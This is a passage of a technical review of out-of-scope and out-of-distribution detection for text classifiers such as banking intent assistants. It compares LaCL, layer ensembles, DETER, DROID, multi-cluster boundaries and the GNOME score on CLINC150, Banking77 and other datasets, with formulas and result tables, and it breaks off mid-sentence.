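Confidence never did worse than chance at detecting the altered examples, but it seldom did much better. Catching 95% of them would have meant flagging between 73% and 95% of ordinary examples, depending on the test.

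Arora and colleagues blame *spurious features*, which help a classifier on its training data without being a sound basis for the label. In MNLI, when two sentences share most of their words, the first often implies the second. A classifier that relies on this overlap will confidently predict that "the banker called the customer" implies "the customer called the banker". HANS consists of pairs like this, where the overlap makes the classifier both wrong and confident. Perplexity does well on HANS because the sentences come from templates whose syntax is unusual for MNLI, so it would probably miss similar pairs in more natural prose.

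The last column shows that a detector can easily recognise all the rule-based alterations once it has seen examples of them. The edited reviews are harder to recognise. Even a detector trained on the test data reached an AUROC of only 77.5%, because the edits change only a few words in a long review. The nearest equivalent for a bank's system might be "don't freeze my account", which differs by one word from a request the system supports.

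None of the eight tests involves intents, and people rarely write "and true is true" five times, so the results show how each score can fail but not how often it would fail on messages from a bank's customers. Some of the results also don't count against the detectors. Arora and colleagues want a system to abstain on challenge data because its answers there are likely to be wrong, but a misspelt "freze my account" is still a request the system supports.

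## Tests with withheld intents, and implicit layer ensembles

Researchers can avoid writing and checking out-of-scope questions by taking a dataset of labelled requests and withholding some of its intents from training. The detector should then flag any message with one of the withheld intents.

### How the test works

The usual version of the test keeps a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents, a setup Zhan and colleagues adopted from a 2019 paper. The classifier trains only on messages with those intents, but the test set covers all the intents. Keeping half of CLINC150 gives 75 known intents and 75 unfamiliar ones. Researchers average the results over several runs because some selections are easier than others.

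Withholding intents produces near-OOD requests because the withheld requests are written in the same style as the known ones and overlap with them in topic. Keeping half of CLINC150's intents usually leaves seven or eight in each domain, so nearly every withheld intent is closely related to some of the known ones. In Banking77, all the intents concern banking.

Withheld intents are a hard but narrow test. The dataset's designers thought each of these intents worth supporting and collected dozens of examples of it. A bank's live messages will include requests that nobody thought of, some of which arrive only once, and in styles that the dataset's writers never used. Larson and colleagues raised a similar objection when they released CLINC150, arguing that excluded classes are few, coherent and substantially different from the known data, whereas real users ask for a broad range of things.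 Their point about coherence still holds, but their point about difference doesn't fit intents withheld at random from CLINC150, which are harder to detect than the dataset's own out-of-scope questions.

The test can also count a helpful response as an error. Suppose a researcher withholds an intent for reporting a lost card but keeps the one for freezing a card. A detector that accepts "I've lost my card" fails, even though freezing the card may be what the customer needs.

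### Adding up the layers

BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, has 12 layers, each revising the embeddings from the layer before. Most distance scores use only the last layer, but earlier layers may hold distinctions that the last layer loses in fine-tuning, such as whether a customer wants to freeze a bank account or food. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies which found that information about syntax is most prominent in BERT's middle layers, while information about meaning is spread across all of them.

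The simplest way to use this information is an *explicit layer ensemble*, which computes a detection score at every layer and adds up the results. Researchers had already done this for images with Mahalanobis distance. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU*, report that direct use of the image method on intents made detection much worse, because the lower and upper layers of a language model are so different. They therefore passed every layer except the last through the tanh function, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1:

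$$s_{\text{ens}}(x)=s_{\text{Maha}}\big(f^{n}(x)\big)+\sum_{1\le \ell<n}s_{\text{Maha}}\big(\tanh(f^{\ell}(x))\big)$$

Here $f^{\ell}(x)$ is the embedding at layer $\ell$ and $n$ is the last layer. Shen and colleagues also changed the classifier's final step to make it less overconfident. With both changes, FPR95 on CLINC150's out-of-scope questions was 10.1%, compared with 10.9% for the last layer alone.

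Cho and colleagues found two faults in explicit ensembles. The first is that the summed score can perform worse than the score from a single layer. When they fine-tuned BERT-base on half of Banking77, adding the other layers raised the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 56.2% to 60.5%. They suspect this happens because Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit. If the last layer typically gives −30 to known messages and −60 to unfamiliar ones, but an early layer varies between −200 and −300 for both groups, the early layer's variation will outweigh the last layer's useful difference. Cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, and summing it across layers lowered FPR95 on the same test from 55.6% to 52.5%.

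Even the sum of cosine similarities often did worse than the best single layer when the unfamiliar messages came from withheld intents. This comparison slightly favors the single layer, because a developer without unfamiliar examples can't know which layer is best, and it wasn't always the last one.

The second fault is the extra computation. Computed directly, Mahalanobis distances to 150 intents at 12 layers take about a billion multiplications per message, roughly as many as BERT-base needs to process ten tokens. Transforming each layer's embedding once, instead of once per intent, cuts the total to under ten million. Cho and colleagues give no timings, but the delay is probably a weaker argument against explicit ensembles than their uneven accuracy.

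### One embedding from twelve layers

In Layer-agnostic Contrastive Learning (LaCL), Cho and colleagues propose an *implicit layer ensemble*, which merges the layers into one embedding during training and scores only that embedding.

Training starts with a batch of 128 messages. LaCL makes two versions of each message and gives both versions the original label. The first is the original text with a random stretch of characters masked. The second is the text translated into German and back, also with some characters masked. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, adds a little more variation.

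BERT processes each version, and LaCL averages the token embeddings at every layer $\ell$ to get one vector of 768 numbers, $h^{\ell}$. A small two-layer network $g$ compresses this vector to 64 numbers, and LaCL joins the 12 results end to end:

$$c^{\ell}=g(h^{\ell}),\qquad z=[c^{1}\oplus c^{2}\oplus\cdots\oplus c^{12}]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means concatenation. Since 12 times 64 is 768, the merged embedding $z$ is the same size as an ordinary BERT-base embedding.

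#### Pulling intents together

*Contrastive training* teaches a model to give similar inputs similar embeddings and to push the others apart. The supervised version uses labels to decide which inputs count as similar. For message $i$, LaCL uses this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCL}}=-\log\sum_{j\in P(i)}\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

$P(i)$ contains the other messages in the batch with the same intent, including the second version of message $i$. The sum in the denominator covers every other message, whatever its intent. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.05, so small differences in similarity have a large effect.

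Suppose a batch contains two freeze requests with a similarity of 0.9 and a transfer request whose similarity to the first freeze request is 0.7. The fraction is $e^{18}/(e^{18}+e^{14})$, or 0.98, so the loss is 0.02. If the transfer request's similarity were 0.95, the fraction would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Training would then push the transfer request away and pull the freeze requests together.

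The loss uses no messages with new intents, so it helps detection only if such messages land in the space that opens between the tighter clusters. They might not, because training could also pull a message about freezing soup towards the freeze requests.

Because the loss acts on $z$, it trains every layer directly, whereas ordinary fine-tuning computes its loss from the last layer and trains the earlier layers only through that layer.

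#### Keeping the layers different

An ensemble gains little from members that all make the same mistakes. LaCL therefore penalises adjacent layers for producing similar numbers in the same position. For dimension $d$ of layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$, it computes

$$\text{cor}^{d}_{(\ell,\ell+1)}=\frac{\sum_b c^{\ell}_{b,d}\,c^{\ell+1}_{b,d}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (c^{\ell}_{b,d})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b (c^{\ell+1}_{b,d})^2}}$$

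where $b$ runs over the messages in the batch. The penalty adds up all the values that reach a margin $m$ of 0.5, and LaCL gives it the same weight as the contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CR}}=\sum_{\ell}\ \sum_{d:\,\text{cor}^d\ge m}\text{cor}^{d}_{(\ell,\ell+1)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{LaCL}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCL}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{CR}}$$

Suppose a batch has three messages and each layer has three dimensions instead of 64. The table gives each message's value in each dimension.

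| Dimension | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | cor | Added to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, −1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 2 | −1, −2, −2 | −1.00 | 0 |

For the first dimension, the numerator is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and each square root is 3, which gives 8/9. The second value falls below the margin, so the penalty for this pair of layers is 0.89.

The penalty is only a rough guard against duplication. In the third dimension, layer 6 contains the same information as layer 5 with the sign reversed, but LaCL adds no penalty. It would also miss a layer that copied another layer's numbers into a different dimension. But LaCL does penalize the first dimension, even though the ordinary correlation coefficient, which subtracts each layer's average first, is −0.5. We therefore need experiments to tell whether the penalty is useful.

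#### Scoring a new message

LaCL, which has no softmax layer, computes $z$ once for a new message and finds the training message with the highest cosine similarity. It predicts that message's intent and uses the similarity as the detection score. The developer sets the threshold from the scores of known messages, as usual.

### What LaCL achieved with BERT-base

Cho and colleagues ran six tests with withheld intents and three with other unfamiliar messages. They compared LaCL with ordinary fine-tuning, with DOC, which has a separate yes-or-no output for each intent, and with six other contrastive methods. They scored most of these methods in four ways, using either cosine similarity or Mahalanobis distance, computed on the last layer alone or summed over all layers.

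The table gives FPR95 as a percentage, averaged over repeated runs. The figures for ordinary fine-tuning use cosine similarity on the last layer. The "best rival" is the lowest figure that any other training method achieved with any of the four scores.

| Known intents | Unfamiliar messages | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best rival | LaCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of CLINC150 | Withheld intents | 27.59 | 21.41 | 18.03 |
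| 50% of CLINC150 | Withheld intents | 38.97 | 30.49 | 26.59 |
| 75% of CLINC150 | Withheld intents | 39.58 | 32.69 | 26.50 |
| 25% of Banking77 | Withheld intents | 34.96 | 26.37 | 23.45 |
| 50% of Banking77 | Withheld intents | 55.56 | 42.91 | 35.71 |
| 75% of Banking77 | Withheld intents | 42.63 | 39.41 | 35.14 |
| CLINC150 | Its out-of-scope questions | 12.13 | 8.37 | 6.67 |
| CLINC150 | Banking77 | 13.10 | 8.40 | 4.86 |
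| CLINC150 | SNIPS | 27.10 | 9.85 | 8.06 |

LaCL had the lowest FPR95 in every test. With half the intents withheld, its AUROC was 94.9% on CLINC150, compared with 92.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 92.9% on Banking77, compared with 88.6%. It also classified known requests slightly more accurately on both datasets. DOC did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, with an FPR95 of 48.2% in the same CLINC150 test, so removing the softmax didn't help by itself.

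LaCL's lead over the best rival is less secure than its lead over ordinary fine-tuning. On all three selections from CLINC150, the best rival was MirrorBERT, a general method for contrastive training of sentence embeddings. On a quarter of Banking77, LaCL led by about three points, but its results and the best rival's each varied by about two points between runs. On half of Banking77, LaCL led by seven points, and its results varied by less than one point.

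That last test may slightly overstate LaCL's performance. Cho and colleagues compared ways of altering the training messages on half of Banking77, where FPR95 ranged from 51.5% for shuffled words to 42.9% for the combination they adopted. They then tested LaCL with that combination, also on half of Banking77. LaCL's lead on CLINC150 suggests that the combination also worked on other data.

A bank using LaCL would still miss many unsupported messages. If 500 such messages resembled the withheld intents in the test on half of Banking77, LaCL would catch about 321 of them at a threshold that accepts 95% of known messages, while ordinary fine-tuning would catch 222.

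The three tests with other unfamiliar messages are easier. Before training, Cho and colleagues removed CLINC150's banking and credit-card domains for the test on Banking77, and seven overlapping intents for the test on SNIPS. On SNIPS, adding up cosine similarities over the layers of an ordinary fine-tuned model lowered FPR95 from 27.1% to 11.5%, which is more than four fifths of LaCL's improvement. The same step improved FPR95 by only about two points on half of CLINC150 and three on half of Banking77.

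#### How much the layers contribute

Cho and colleagues added LaCL's parts one at a time on half of Banking77 to see where its improvement comes from. These runs are separate from those in the previous table, so the figures differ slightly.

| Training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.39% | 88.53% |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 39.55% | 91.68% |
| Plus merged layers | 37.62% | 92.23% |
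| Plus the penalty on similar layers | 35.13% | 92.84% |

The contrastive loss accounted for 15.8 points of the 20.3-point reduction in FPR95, or 78%. Merging the layers contributed about 10% and the penalty about 12%. These shares might change if the parts were added in a different order, and the study doesn't report how much these results varied. In the main tests on half of Banking77, many methods varied by two points or more, so the separate gains from merging and from the penalty are not very certain.

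Lower layers seem to provide most of the benefit from merging. Using only the upper six layers for scoring raised LaCL's FPR95 from 35.1% to 37.3%. Leaving the lower six out of training as well raised it to 38.7%, barely better than the contrastive loss alone. The embeddings in these tests have 384 dimensions instead of 768, which may explain some of the increase.

Scoring each of LaCL's layers separately and summing the scores worked less well than scoring the merged embedding. On half of Banking77, FPR95 rose from 35.7% to 42.7% with cosine similarity and from 47.7% to 69.0% with Mahalanobis distance. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the merged embedding already contains the layers' useful information. Mahalanobis distance did worse than cosine similarity even on the merged embedding, probably because contrastive training doesn't produce the evenly shaped clusters that it assumes.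 A developer who adopts LaCL should therefore keep the cosine score.

### The improvement since 2019

Results on CLINC150's own out-of-scope questions seem to show very fast progress. In 2019, Larson and colleagues caught 52.3% of these questions with BERT and a threshold on its highest probability. In tests by Cho and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning caught 87.9% (an FPR95 of 12.1%) and LaCL caught 93.3%.

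The switch from probability to cosine similarity explains almost none of the first increase. In the 2023 study that used ChatGPT to write hard questions, scoring by BERT's highest probability also gave an FPR95 of 12.1% on CLINC150's original out-of-scope questions. That study used the same kind of model and score as Larson and colleagues but got far higher recall.

Most of the difference probably comes from the 2019 threshold, which Larson and colleagues tuned with very little weight on out-of-scope questions. Their classifier labelled 96.2% of supported requests correctly, so the threshold can't have flagged more than 3.8% of them as out-of-scope. It probably flagged far fewer, since some of the errors must have been wrong labels. FPR95, by contrast, allows false alarms on 5% of supported requests.

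Differences in how each team trained BERT may also have contributed, and only running the 2019 model at both thresholds would separate their effect from that of the threshold. Still, the 5.5-point gap between ordinary fine-tuning and LaCL better measures what the new training adds on these questions than the 41-point gap between LaCL and the 2019 result.

### What LaCL gets wrong

Cho and colleagues looked at LaCL's errors on CLINC150 with the threshold set to accept 95% of supported requests. Many of the out-of-scope questions that it accepted contain a word strongly associated with a known intent:

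| Out-of-scope question | Intent that LaCL assigned |
|---|---|
| "Where can i find cheap rental skis nearby" | Car rental |
| "What oil is best for chicken" | Changing a car's oil |
| "Check battery health on this device" | Jump-starting a car |
| "Who invented the internet" | Who made the assistant |

This is the same problem as with "freeze" in the soup question. Merging 12 layers doesn't solve it, perhaps because the contrastive loss still rewards any word that reliably identifies an intent. Of the 100 training examples for the intent to send a text message, 96 contain the word "text".

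That reliance also causes false alarms. LaCL flagged "tell fred that i don't have his guitar", which asks the assistant to send a message but doesn't contain "text". It also flagged misspelled requests, such as one about "alorie intake", and informal ones, such as "this charge is bs", which belongs to the intent for reporting fraud. For some misspelled requests, including the one about calories, the nearest training message still had the right intent. A bank could reduce these false alarms by correcting spelling before scoring, though this might also turn unfamiliar names into familiar words.

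A few of the apparent errors are labeling mistakes in CLINC150. For example, the dataset labels "Give me the weather forecast for today" as out-of-scope, even though weather is one of its 150 intents. A detector that correctly accepts this request is scored as having missed an out-of-scope input.

LaCL's design also depends on the number of layers. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would have to choose new settings by hand for a different model. BERT-large, for instance, has 24 layers, and its embeddings of 1,024 numbers can't be divided evenly into 24 parts. All their tests used BERT-base, so the results don't show whether merging layers helps larger models, whose last layers may already preserve more of the useful distinctions.

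### Methods since LaCL

Three newer methods change the embedding model, the training outliers or the boundary around each intent, rather than the layers. The first two come from largely the same team.

*Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) introduces DETER, which combines two frozen embedding models: a general-purpose sentence encoder and a model trained on unlabelled CLINC150 messages to reconstruct each message from a damaged copy. A network with 1.5 million trainable parameters sorts the combined embeddings into the known intents and an extra class for everything else. Its training outliers are questions from a reading-comprehension dataset and mixtures of known requests made by the method of Zhan and colleagues. DETER also flags any message whose highest probability is below 0.7. Training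 takes little compute, but the system still has to run both embedding models on every message.

In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) describe an extended version with more experiments. They found that a few hundred outliers of each kind were enough and that adding more made little difference.

Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, use a much smaller frozen model with 22 million parameters. They divide each intent's training messages into two clusters and draw a boundary around each one. If $\mu$ is the average distance from a cluster's messages to its centre and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those distances, the radius is

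$$r=\mu+\lambda\sigma$$

The system flags a message that falls outside every boundary. If $\mu$ is 10 and $\sigma$ is 2, a message at a distance of 11.5 is outside the boundary when $\lambda$ is 0.5 but inside it when $\lambda$ is 1. Two clusters can accommodate an intent that customers express in two quite different ways.

These papers report F1 instead of FPR95. The table gives the OOD F1 followed by the average F1 for known intents, both as percentages. DA-ADB, which learns one boundary per intent, was generally the strongest earlier method in these papers' comparisons.

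| Dataset | Intents known | DA-ADB | DETER | DROID | Multi-cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 25% | 93.2 / 79.6 | 98.4 / 92.2 | 98.6 / 94.0 | 95.0 / 71.8 |
| CLINC150 | 50% | 90.1 / 85.6 | 96.3 / 92.0 | 96.5 / 93.8 | 92.0 / 80.0 |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 86.0 / 88.4 | 92.5 / 92.2 | 92.5 / 93.2 | 87.1 / 66.3 |
| Banking77 | 25% | 86.6 / 73.1 | 97.9 / 87.5 | 96.6 / 85.0 | 94.0 / 75.8 |
| Banking77 | 50% | 81.9 / 82.5 | 95.4 / 88.3 | 94.4 / 87.9 | 88.2 / 74.9 |
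| Banking77 | 75% | 69.4 / 85.9 | 93.3 / 87.9 | 91.2 / 89.1 | 86.5 / 70.3 |

#### An easier test on Banking77

The Banking77 test sets for DETER and DROID also contain CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope questions, which are much easier for a banking assistant to detect than withheld banking intents, so the large apparent gains on Banking77 may overstate how much detection has improved. Zhan and colleagues used the extra questions only with CLINC150. The Banking77 figures for DA-ADB probably come from tests without them too, because Zawbaa and colleagues say they followed the methods and results published with TEXTOIR, a software platform for detecting unknown intents.

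A hypothetical detector shows how much this could matter. When 75% of Banking77's intents are known, the test set has 2,320 supported requests and 760 with withheld intents. Suppose the detector flags 10% of the supported requests, 75% of the requests with withheld intents and 97% of CLINC150's questions.

| Test set | Caught | Missed | False alarms | OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 only | 570 | 190 | 232 | 73.0% |
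| With CLINC150's questions added | 1,734 | 226 | 232 | 88.3% |

The same detector's score rises by 15 points even though it is no better at finding withheld banking intents. With only 25% of intents known, a system that flagged every message as OOD would get an OOD F1 of 90.3% on the expanded test set. DETER's 97.9% is clearly better, especially since its F1 for known intents is also high. But its improvement over earlier methods is probably smaller than the difference in scores suggests.

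#### What counts as unfamiliar

The withheld intents may also have appeared in the training data. Zawbaa and colleagues write that "unselected intents and synthetic outliers" served as out-of-scope examples in training and validation. If the unselected intents were the ones withheld for the test, the classifier was trained and validated on examples of the classes it was supposed to treat as unfamiliar. When they describe the outliers, they mention only mixtures and reading-comprehension questions, so the sentence may just be badly worded. The text used to adapt the second embedding model could also have included messages with withheld CLINC150 intents, though without labels.

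Without that adaptation, the OOD F1 on a quarter of Banking77 fell from 97.9% to 89.8%, and the F1 for known intents fell from 87.5% to 65.6%. Adapting the model on technical-support questions instead gave similarly low scores. A bank using DETER would probably need many unlabelled messages like the ones its assistant receives.

Rashwan and colleagues say they set DROID's threshold using only in-distribution data, but the validation set they describe also contains 221 unrelated questions. This means they used some out-of-distribution examples to set the threshold, though this is less serious than using examples of the withheld intents, because a bank could easily collect unrelated questions too.

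#### The price of a tight boundary

The multi-cluster method beats DA-ADB on OOD F1 in every test in the table, but is much worse on known intents in most of them. With 75% of CLINC150's intents known, its overall accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 87.4% for DA-ADB. Xu and colleagues blame the small models that assign intents to accepted messages and suggest replacing them.

The boundary may be partly responsible. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 on CLINC150. If the distances within a cluster are roughly normal, about 31% of the cluster's own training messages fall outside its boundary. The system won't flag them all, because some will fall inside a neighbouring cluster's boundary, but a better intent classifier can't recover the ones it does flag. They also used some unfamiliar messages to choose $\lambda$, so the method doesn't entirely avoid using outliers.

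None of the three papers includes LaCL in its comparisons, and F1 at a single threshold can't be converted into FPR95, so these results can't show whether a better embedding model has made merging layers unnecessary. A direct test would evaluate LaCL's training and the newer methods on the same withheld intents, then compare how many each catches when all flag the same share of supported requests.

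## Tests with a different dataset as the unfamiliar input

Researchers can also take the unfamiliar input from another dataset. For example, they can train a classifier on film reviews and check whether the detector flags news stories. This kind of test takes the least work to set up, because public datasets are easy to download and nobody has to check thousands of questions against a list of intents.

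The unfamiliar input is usually far OOD. Datasets compiled by different people for different purposes tend to differ in topic, length, format and style all at once, and a detector needs to pick up only one of those differences. Many pairs are also unrealistic, such as banking queries paired with film reviews. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* leaves out pairs in which the second dataset belongs to a different task, because users usually know what a system is for.

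### Confidence and perplexity on 14 pairs

Arora and colleagues compared RoBERTa's confidence with GPT-2's perplexity on 14 pairs of known and unfamiliar data, as they did on the challenge datasets. Two of the pairs involve semantic shift and are tests with withheld classes. When the five most common categories of HuffPost stories were known and the other 36 were unfamiliar, confidence had an AUROC of 78.9% and perplexity 60.2%. When four of 14 classes of Wikipedia text were known, the figures were 88.8% and 75.4%, but perplexity raised fewer false alarms on this pair when both scores had to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts.

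The other 12 pairs involve background shift, where both datasets are for the same task. SST-2 contains short extracts from film reviews, IMDB contains full film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. SNLI, MNLI and RTE all contain sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence implies the other. The table is in order of how much accuracy the classifier lost on the unfamiliar data.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Perplexity AUROC | Confidence AUROC | Accuracy at home | Accuracy on foreign data |
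|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2% | 45.1% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4% | 55.5% | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9% | 66.2% | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7% | 56.1% | 84.8% | 80.4% |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6% | 61.8% | 98.2% | 93.2% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9% | 82.6% | 95.5% | 89.2% |
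| MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 76.5% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9% | 85.9% | 98.2% | 88.9% |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7% | 75.6% | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | 90.1% | 67.5% |

Perplexity outperformed confidence on every pair except MNLI and RTE, much as the derivation from background features predicts. But confidence did better where the classifier lost more accuracy, as the last two columns show. Its AUROC was above 75% wherever the loss exceeded six points, and never above 67.1% elsewhere. Arora and colleagues explain that a well-calibrated classifier should be confident about foreign inputs that it labels correctly. By that standard, some of confidence's low scores here reflect behavior a developer would want.

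Suppose a classifier trained on SST-2 receives 1,000 Yelp reviews and a detector flags 950 of them. If the flags are unrelated to whether the classifier's label is right, the detector prevents about 53 wrong answers and blocks about 897 correct ones. Under the same assumptions, a detector applied to 1,000 RTE pairs given to a classifier trained on SNLI would prevent about 309 wrong answers and block about 641 correct ones. Arora and colleagues suggest that when a classifier generalises this well, adapting it to the new domain may be more worthwhile than detection.

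They also split MNLI by genre and treated each of five genres as familiar in turn. Perplexity beat confidence on all 20 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar genres, with AUROCs between 60.6% and 92.7%, compared with 45.3% to 59.2% for confidence. There was little reason to expect lower confidence on the unfamiliar genres. For example, a classifier trained on text from Slate magazine was more accurate on all four other genres than on Slate itself.

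### Detection without fine-tuning

Neither of these scores uses distances between embeddings, which did well in the tests with intents. Uppaal and colleagues computed distance scores from pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning it, so they used the familiar texts only as a reference for measuring distance.

Most of their tests used 20 Newsgroups, a set of posts from online discussion groups, as the familiar data. The table gives FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance. "Best fine-tuned" is the lowest FPR95 among the fine-tuning methods they tried.

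| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Pretrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.0% | 8.7% | 1.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI | 0.0% | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 0.0% | 28.5% | 24.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 1.2% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Image captions | 0.0% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | HuffPost stories | 0.0% | 23.4% | 21.9% |
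| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150's out-of-scope questions | 0.0% | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Some HuffPost categories | Withheld HuffPost categories | 93.9% | 46.7% | 46.7% |

The pretrained model detected inputs from every other dataset almost perfectly, but it was of little use on the withheld news categories, where random guessing would give 95% (lower is better). The nearest-neighbour score did slightly better on those categories, at 84.5%, but still far worse than after fine-tuning.

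How hard it is to detect CLINC150's out-of-scope questions depends on the familiar texts. When those were short requests to an assistant, Larson and colleagues' BERT classifier missed nearly half of the questions in 2019, and LaCL still missed 6.7%. Here, a model with no training for the task catches all of them because the familiar texts are long forum posts.

#### One clump or many

Uppaal and colleagues attribute both results to where each model places its embeddings. In the pretrained model, the average embeddings of the 20 discussion topics were only 1.5° apart, so all the posts formed one tight clump, and film sentences and image captions fell outside it. A pretrained model would probably place a bank's messages in a similar clump, with a question about mortgages somewhere in the middle and a film review well outside.

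After one pass through the training data, the topic averages were 91° apart. Fine-tuning had split the clump into one cluster per topic and spread the clusters out. This makes withheld news categories easier to detect, since they no longer overlap with the known ones, but it makes text from a different dataset harder to detect. The fine-tuned model tends to place such text between the clusters it most resembles, and each cluster is looser than the original clump. The average angle between a post and the centre of its own topic rose from 4.3° to 19.6°.

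Detection of unfamiliar text got worse as fine-tuning went on, so Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early. How much accuracy this sacrifices depends on the task. With IMDB as the familiar data, ordinary fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 93.8% and an FPR95 of 25.4% after one pass. Nine more passes improved accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised FPR95 to 61.8%, so the extra training did far more harm than good. With 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data and RTE as the unfamiliar data, the best of the paper's three main fine-tuning methods had an FPR95 of 18.0% after one pass and 24.8% after ten, but accuracy rose from 76.3% to 86.2%, so most developers would keep training.

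They also tried freezing the pretrained model and training only a classification layer on top. This preserved the clump, but accuracy on 20 Newsgroups was about 61% even after 100 passes through the training data.

### What fine-tuning discards

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. Their explanation is that a pretrained model represents general properties of a text, such as its length and word order, and fine-tuning erases this information because the labels don't depend on it.

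One study fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and saved copies of the model during training. For each copy, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict two properties of a sentence from its embedding: its length, and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning went on, both properties became harder to predict, and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews as out-of-distribution also fell.

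One decline may not have caused the other, since fine-tuning changes almost everything about the embeddings. Chen and colleagues therefore tried three training techniques that keep a model closer to its pretrained state. Across four tests with background shift, these lowered the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 81.0% to between 60.3% and 78.4%. That supports the explanation, but the pretrained model had an FPR95 of 29.9% before fine-tuning, so even the best technique recovered only about two fifths of the loss.

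#### Using both models

A developer who can't preserve the pretrained features inside the classifier can keep a second, pretrained copy of the model. Chen and colleagues' GNOME score does this. It takes the Mahalanobis distance $M(x)$ in each model, rescales it by the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the distances for familiar validation texts, and averages the two:

$$s_{\text{GNOME}}(x)=-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{M_{\text{pre}}(x)-\mu_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}+\frac{M_{\text{ft}}(x)-\mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right]$$

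Without the rescaling, the model with the larger distances would dominate the score, a problem Cho and colleagues suspected in sums over layers. Suppose a film review is three standard deviations farther out than usual in the pretrained model but at the usual distance in the fine-tuned one, so its score is −1.5. A question with a withheld intent might have the opposite pattern and also score −1.5. The detector detects both, though each signal is only half as strong as in the model that picks it up.

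The table gives FPR95 for each model alone and for the combination, along with the average number of tokens in a familiar and an unfamiliar text. The tweets and Wikipedia comments come from datasets for detecting toxic language.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Average lengths | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | GNOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 19 and 230 | 0.0% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 230 and 19 | 1.5% | 47.8% | 8.2% |
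| Tweets | Wikipedia comments | 17 and 68 | 44.4% | 88.5% | 53.4% |
| Wikipedia comments | Tweets | 68 and 17 | 73.7% | 96.3% | 85.9% |
| HuffPost stories | Withheld categories | 30 and 29 | 90.1% | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| AG News stories | Withheld categories | 23 and 21 | 87.6% | 64.1% | 63.3% |
| ROSTD | Its unsupported requests | 7 and 7 | 31.3% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| CLINC150 | Its out-of-scope questions | 8 and 9 | 73.3% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

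GNOME had the best (lowest) average of any method in the study, at 36.5%, compared with 44.6% for the runner-up. Averaging the scores of five separately fine-tuned models gave 55.4%, so the gain comes from combining two different kinds of model rather than from using several. GNOME is a hedge against not knowing which kind of shift to expect, and a developer who does know can usually do a little better with one model. Judging by the last two rows, a bank that mostly receives unsupported requests in ordinary chat would probably do better with the fine-tuned model alone.

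Perplexity did worse than the classifier's confidence on both toxicity pairs, with an FPR95 of 94.5% on one and 96.8% on the other. Both pairs involve background shift, so the advantage that Arora and colleagues found for perplexity on reviews and sentence pairs evidently doesn't extend to every change of source.

### Scoring tokens instead of their average

Many distance scores represent a text by the average of its token embeddings, which can hide what makes the text unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. Every familiar text has one token embedding near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The average is near (0, 0) in both groups, so no distance between averages can separate them.

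AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a set of directions $w_j$, and for each direction it gives more weight to the tokens that lie farthest along it:

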